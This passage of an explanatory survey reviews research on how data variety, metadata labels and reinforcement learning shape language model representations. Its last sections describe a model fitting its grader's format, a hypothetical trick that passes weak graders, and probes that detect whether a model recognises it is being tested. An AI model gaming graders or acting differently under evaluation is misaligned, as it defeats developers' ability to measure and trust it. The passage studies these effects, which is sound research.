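When a sentence is repeated exactly, the model can learn the sentence instead of the fact. In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and found that adding paraphrases raised recall from 9.7% to 96.6%. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) notes that five restatements were enough in their experiments. Varying the wording works like moving the coin in CoinRun, because the model can no longer rely on wording that always accompanied the fact.

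Newer work suggests that paraphrases are a weak form of variety. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 36 recent scientific papers, legal opinions and medical cases to compare paraphrases with "auxiliary views", which explained the same material as a blog post, a textbook chapter or a set of questions and answers. The researchers resumed the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model, using the same number of tokens in every condition, and measured the change in its accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

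| Added text | Stated facts | Inferences from the facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| The original documents | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases of each | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

In a related experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model gained little from the auxiliary views, and the advantage grew from 7 billion parameters upwards. The 7-billion-parameter model trained only on these views assigned lower probability to the exact phrases in the documents, so it had learned the content but learned the wording less well. One worry is that the language model that wrote the views had already drawn the inferences. Lee and colleagues found that the tested phrases appeared less often in the views than in the original documents, but a view could still contain a conclusion in other words.

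Varied training data may also help a model retrieve facts without changing how it stores each one. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), two models learned the same capitals from plain statements, and both recalled them more than 99% of the time in that form. Only the model trained earlier on other forms of request could reliably produce the new facts in a list. A developer might therefore get some of the benefit by varying the forms of request in the training data, without rewriting every fact many times.

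### A variable planted in ordinary-looking text

In all these studies, the variable of interest comes with many others that nobody controls. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Alexandru-Iulius Jerpelea, August 2026) comes closest to a controlled test in language. Jerpelea had a language model write 400,000 short documents and nudged its activations at every token along one of eight directions, which stood for unrelated features the model already had. A hidden process chose the direction, keeping the same one 95% of the time and otherwise moving to one of its two neighbours on a ring. The text still looked fairly natural, and each token gave only about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence about the active direction.

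Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter student on the documents alone. One control student learned from text written without nudging. The other learned from text with the same eight directions, but the process could jump from any direction to any other. This second control separates learning to recognise the eight states from learning how they follow one another.

A linear probe on the main student correctly identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the hidden process and the writer's exact probabilities. The probe's fit to the ideal observer's belief state had an *R*² of 0.49, compared with 0.41 for the second control on the same documents. This gap disappeared in the part of each document before the first switch, where knowing the order of the states can't help, which suggests that the main student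 had learned something about the order as well as the states.

The order also affected how the student arranged the states. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state and looked for a plane in which the eight averages formed a circle. He used only the text before the first switch, because a model that remembers the last few tokens mixes each state with its neighbours, which is enough to produce a ring. The best circle still explained 38% of the variation between the averages, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In both controls, the true order did not fit unusually well.

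The experiment shows that changing the order of a hidden variable can change how a model represents it, even when the same values appear in the text. It used one kind of ring and one student for each set of documents, and Jerpelea didn't edit the activations to see whether the student used the ring.

### Correlated words

A ring can also form in a model that predicts no sequence at all. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress a list of which of 10,000 words appear in a passage, then reconstruct the list. It reconstructs word *i* as

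*f̂*ᵢ = ReLU(‖*w*ᵢ‖² *f*ᵢ + Σ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ) *f*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ)

Here *f*ᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise, *w*ᵢ is its direction, *b*ᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative results with 0. The sum over the other words *j* is interference. Interference only does harm in the toy model of toxicity, but it can help when two words often appear together. For example, "December" in a passage is evidence for "Christmas", so the network gives them overlapping directions.

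Months close in the calendar appear together more often than distant ones, and the network arranged the 12 months in a circle. The same mechanism might explain the ring in Jerpelea's student, since neighbouring states appear close together in the text. The data would still have shaped the representation, but the ring could form without the student using it to track beliefs.

The network relies most on related words when reconstructing rare ones. It could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when that was the only word in the list, but did much better when related words were present. A probe might therefore find a rare concept in ordinary text and miss it in an unusual setting, much as the taxi network lost track of its location on unusual routes. Correlations also make the arrangement of features more predictable. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025),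 networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features much more similarly when the inputs were correlated throughout, with similarity scores of 0.80 to 0.92, compared with about 0.17 for uncorrelated inputs.

A model can also learn a clear, usable representation of a variable without any correlations in the input if the answers depend on that variable. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to give the direction from one American city to another, using each pair only once so that no two cities appeared together more often than any others. The network still developed a map from which linear probes could read the coordinates of held-out cities (*R*² of 0.98). Keeping only the map directions in the activations lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%.

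### Naming the source

Developers can also label each document with a latent variable, such as its source. The model then does not have to infer the source, which can help or hurt. If every game by Anna or Ben began with the player's name, a model would not need to learn to recognise the players from their moves, and it could do badly on games without names.

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial languages whose hidden rules they controlled. Labels in training improved performance when the later prompt was long enough to reveal which rules applied, and reduced it when the prompt was too short. A likely reason is that labels make it easier to learn what each source is like, but give the model less practice at guessing which rules apply from a few words.

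Detailed labels speed up pretraining on web text more than broad ones do. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model given each document's web address needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, while broad labels for quality or topic didn't noticeably speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that a fine-grained quality score also speeds up training, although combining it with the address adds nothing. Probes also identified a document's topic slightly better in models trained with detailed labels. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that the site's name is enough to speed up training, but its ending, such as ".org", is not. A model can usually infer a broad topic from a sentence or two, but it would need much longer to discover the groupings that a site's name provides.

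Li and colleagues compared their method with an alternative that labels each training text as toxic or non-toxic and later prompts the model to continue a text labelled non-toxic. On the prompts in the earlier table, the labelled model had a toxicity score of 18.99, close to the 16.25 of the 10% toxic mixture with weak steering. On a second set of prompts, chosen because they tend to draw out toxic replies, the labelled model scored 30.09 and the steered one 20.09.

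## Reinforcement learning after pretraining

After pretraining a language model on human text, developers usually train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict good answers that people or other models have written, which is behaviour cloning again. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader is often a short program that checks the final answer to a maths problem.

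The training trajectories then come from the model itself, so what it can learn depends on what it already writes. A common update averages

(*r* − *r̄*) ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)

over several answers *y* to a problem *x*. Here *r* is an answer's score, *r̄* is the average score for that problem, and ∇ gives the change in weights that most quickly makes *y* more likely. If all the answers get the same score, the update is zero. Suppose a model finds the correct answer once in 1,000 tries, and training samples eight answers per problem. At least one of the eight is correct only 0.8% of the time, so there is rarely anything to reinforce. This suggests that reward mostly strengthens abilities a model already has, although many small improvements could still add up to something new.

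### What each hypothesis predicts

Under the reuse hypothesis, the pretrained model (the base model) already represents the variables it needs, and reinforcement learning changes only when it acts on them. Under the creation hypothesis, reinforcement learning leads the model to represent variables that the base model did not.

| Measurement | Reuse | Creation |
|---|---|---|
| Probes fitted separately to each model | Equally accurate before and after | Accurate only after |
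| One dictionary of features fitted to both models | Nearly all features shared | Some features only in the trained model |
| Adding the base model's own directions to its activations | Recovers most of the improvement | Recovers little |
| Many attempts by the base model | Solve the problems that training fixed | Still fail on some |

### Steering a base model at the right moments

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild trained reasoning models from their base models. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector that makes the base model write that kind of sentence when added to the base model's activations.

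The two models then worked through each problem together. The base model wrote the text, and wherever the models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add. The researchers measured how much of the improvement this hybrid recovered:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The table compares three reasoning models built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The first three numeric columns give percent accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

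| Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8% |
| Fine-tuning on another model's solutions | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3% |

Across three sets of problems, recovery averaged about 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for four trained on another model's solutions. Hybrids for the models trained by reinforcement learning needed steering on only about 5% to 12% of tokens. In controls on two of these models, both the content and the timing of the steering mattered. Choosing the steering category at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and steering with random vectors made the hybrid worse than the base model.

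This is good evidence for reuse, but it leaves a lot unexplained in larger models. On the two harder sets of problems, recovery was at least 95% for the smallest model trained by reinforcement learning and only 49% to 60% for the two largest. The vectors were also trained on the reasoning model's choice of tokens, so they may contain some of what that model had learned. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for fine-tuned models could be a failure to find good vectors.

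The timing may also depend on a new variable, since a model may have to represent that the last step is doubtful to know when to check a result. In the hybrid, the trained model decides the timing, so the experiment can't show whether the base model represents this doubt.

### Comparing features before and after

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through training on maths problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. They used the same dictionary for the base model and every later checkpoint, so they could compare each feature across training.

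The changes were small and mostly in layers close to the output. The largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27. However, the researchers fitted the dictionary to activations at the end of the problem statement, so it could miss features that appear only while the model is working on a solution. In a related model, they took 29 problems that the base model got wrong and the trained one got right, and found that the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

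Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, made a more direct comparison by training models from the same base and on the same data with either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Their method, a crosscoder, fits one set of features to several models but gives each feature a separate vector *d* in each model. The share

‖*d*(trained)‖ / (‖*d*(base)‖ + ‖*d*(trained)‖)

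is about 0.5 for a shared feature and close to 1 for one that is specific to the trained model. Fine-tuning produced many features with a share above 0.8, while reinforcement learning produced few.

The researchers then took the questions that only the trained model answered correctly and looked for features that were more active on them after reinforcement learning. They found 50 such features in one model and 16 in another. Setting these features to zero in the trained models lowered accuracy on those questions by 14 to 46 percentage points, and strengthening them in the base models raised it by 12.5 to 55.6 points.

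Those gains look larger than they are because the base models had answered every one of these questions wrong, so any edit that changed their answers could only raise the score. Most of the questions are multiple choice with four or five options, so random answers would score 20% to 25%. The largest gains are well above that, but the smallest are not.

Feature dictionaries can also distort the behaviour they are meant to explain. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) traces a model's use of software tools after reinforcement learning to one crosscoder feature. But replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction of them raised correct tool use from 19% to about 50%.

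How much a model appears to change also depends on the prompts. In a preliminary test on prompts about safety, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that reinforcement learning left activations almost identical to the base model's, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. For models fine-tuned on another model's answers, the similarity was 0.79 to 0.96. The paper warns against generalizing from this result about reinforcement learning, since models that barely changed can't show what happens when training has a large effect.

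### New rules and new images

The best-known evidence for change is behavioural. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model that takes text and images as input. Its two tasks were a card game, where it had to combine four card values to make 24, and a navigation task, where it had to follow directions through a city. They fine-tuned the model first, then continued with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation.

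They then changed something that had been constant in training. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings had always counted as 10, but now counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, "north" and "east" became "left" and "right". In separate tests, they changed the cards' colour or the city. The scores below are percentages and comparable only within a row.

| Change | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
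|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New kind of directions, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New kind of directions, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The prompt stated the rule each time, but a model could succeed in training without reading it, because a king was always worth 10. More fine-tuning seems to have made the model ignore the rule, while reinforcement learning left its ability to read rules intact and made it somewhat better at the task. This result is as consistent with reinforcement learning reusing an existing ability as with it creating a new one. The advantage of reinforcement learning also depends on the starting point. It failed without prior fine-tuning, and it couldn't repair a model that had already been fine-tuned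 too much.

Chu and colleagues also found that the model named the cards in an image more accurately after reinforcement learning and less accurately after more fine-tuning. They measured only outputs, so the improvement could come from better vision or from better use of information the model already extracted. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) examined the internal representations of models of this kind. In a grid game, probes on the part that processes images stayed between 65.6% and 68.9% accurate throughout training. In the deep layers of the language model, probe accuracy rose from 46.4% to 60.7%, and attention to the image increased. Reward had therefore changed the language model's representations without any need for new perception, by making information explicit that was already available in the visual part.

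Part of the difference between the training methods may also come from their data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the gap to the data and proposes narrowing it by filtering the fine-tuning examples.

### Learning from one's own mistakes without reward

An agent can learn from its own actions even when nobody scores them. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with expert demonstrations of tasks such as shopping online and planning trips. At each step, the model proposed several other actions, and the researchers carried them out and recorded the results. For example, a wrong date in a booking form might produce an error message.

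They used these results in two ways. In implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the next state *s*′ from the current state *s* and its own action *a*, with the loss

−log *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

and then trains on the expert's actions as usual. In self-reflection, the model writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, based on what each action led to. It then learns to produce both the explanation and the expert's action.

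When the model acts without checking first, it sees outcomes that the expert's records lack, and world modelling rewards it for predicting them.

The table gives the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter model in percent.

| Task | Imitation only | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Trip planning | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Household tasks | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
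| Household tasks, unfamiliar settings | 63.3 | 78.1 | 72.7 |

Both methods beat imitation in all eight environments, with all three models tested. World modelling kept improving as the model tried more alternatives at each step, which suggests that the non-expert actions help. When reinforcement learning was added in three environments, models that had started with early experience also outperformed those that had started with imitation alone.

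The alternatives branch off from the expert's path, so they wouldn't reveal much about places the expert never approaches, such as the warehouse stairwell. The evidence is also only behavioural. Zhang and colleagues call the first method world modelling because of what it trains the model to predict, but they didn't probe or edit the model's activations to check for a representation of the environment.

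### Scored attempts in the prompt

Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts its earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt. Models often improve as attempts accumulate, which researchers have described as reinforcement learning in context. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores cause the improvement. They compared true scores with reversed scores, random scores and no scores on programming problems and simulated science tasks.

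The curves hardly changed. Even with reversed scores, the model did clearly better than with no earlier attempts in the prompt. In another test, six models received the same attempts with different scores. True scores gave the best result in only 14 of the 360 combinations of model and problem. In 133, the attempts helped but random or reversed scores worked at least as well, and in the remaining 213, performance did not improve.

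The models mostly seem to imitate what is in the prompt. With no attempts shown, 16.3% of one model's programs matched the structure of one of ten stored attempts. Showing the ten attempts without scores raised this to 34.3%. Including the worst attempt in the prompt raised its average log-probability per token by 0.416. Adding or reversing scores changed the effect for the best and worst attempts by at most 0.058, about 14% of that increase, though always in the direction expected from reinforcement learning.

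Whether the model repeated an attempt depended more on the attempt's position in the list than on its score. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised how often the model repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%. Telling the model not to repeat earlier attempts made almost no difference.

These results suggest that, for ordinary language models, a score has much less influence as text in the prompt than when training uses it to decide which answers to reinforce. The results concern only outputs and their probabilities, so they don't show how clearly the models represented the scores internally. They also don't cover models trained specifically to learn from scores in a prompt.

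### Fitting the grader

In reinforcement learning, a variable is useful to the model if it helps predict the score, whether or not it is related to what the developers wanted. Suppose a model solves 30% of maths problems, but only 10% of its answers are in a format the grader can read, whether they are right or wrong, so it scores 3%. Solving twice as many problems would raise the score to 6%, while always using the right format would raise it to 30%.

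Du and colleagues measured something similar inside a model. The features that grew most during training responded to arithmetic symbols, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps, while features for the objects and units in a problem weakened. Training raised the share of answers in the required format from 9.2% to 53.3%, and the share that were both correct and in that format from 5.0% to 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Adding the strengthened features to the base model's activations had about the same effect as training, with 60.0% of answers in the required format and 19.2% both correct and in that format. Accuracy regardless of format rose clearly only after 2,000 more training steps, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

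The model had adapted to its grader but may not have represented it, since a fixed habit is enough when every task requires the same format. Tracking the grader becomes useful when graders differ. Suppose an honest program passes any grader 60% of the time, while a trick always passes weak graders and never passes strong ones. If half the graders are weak, honest programs score 60%, the trick scores 50%, and choosing between them according to the grader scores 80%. If all the graders are weak, always using the trick scores 100%, so tracking the grader doesn't help, just as tracking a source that never varies doesn't improve prediction. An agent with that habit might keep using the trick elsewhere, which would be a form of goal misgeneralisation.

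None of these feature comparisons tested for a variable that distinguishes one grader from another. A robotics study gives a simpler example of how predicting a score can organise a network's features. In *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a network trained to estimate value placed images from the same stage of a task close together, because value rises as the task progresses, while a network trained to imitate actions mixed images from different stages. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the features, so it is only suggestive.

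### Signs of a test

Whether a task is a test could also help predict its score, if tests have different graders or standards from ordinary use. But if every task in reinforcement learning is a test, that training alone does not reward a model for distinguishing tests from ordinary use. The model could instead learn the distinction in pretraining, because human text contains many exam questions and ordinary conversations.

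Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this distinction in six open models. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a real user or an evaluation, then used it to separate benchmark questions from real conversations. At the best layer, the probe scored above 0.7 for every model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

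They also followed two Olmo 3 models through training. The base models already separated the two kinds of prompt, and fine-tuning made the separation clearer. The probe's direction hardly changed after that, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between the fine-tuned model and both later stages. In the last stage, which uses reinforcement learning, the share of answers that showed some sign of recognising a test rose from 3.8% to 6.1% in the larger model. This looks like new use of an existing variable, although the share rose less in the smaller model, from 2.5% to 3.2%.

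Across prompts, the probe's score correlated only weakly with what a model wrote about being tested (below 0.19). Pushing the activations towards "evaluation" made several models mention tests more often. But the researchers derived this direction from prompts that mention evaluators, so the push may just make the subject more likely to come up. This result doesn't show that the models behave differently when they recognise a test.

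The probe may also partly detect topic or style, since benchmark questions differ from conversations in both. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested ten probes on a model built for studying unstated awareness of being tested. On the same scale, the best probe had a median score of only 0.661 across four benchmarks, and another scored 0.931 on one benchmark but below chance on a second. The Olmo 3 results are therefore stronger evidence that the later training left one direction unchanged than that this direction reliably measures whether a model recognises a test.
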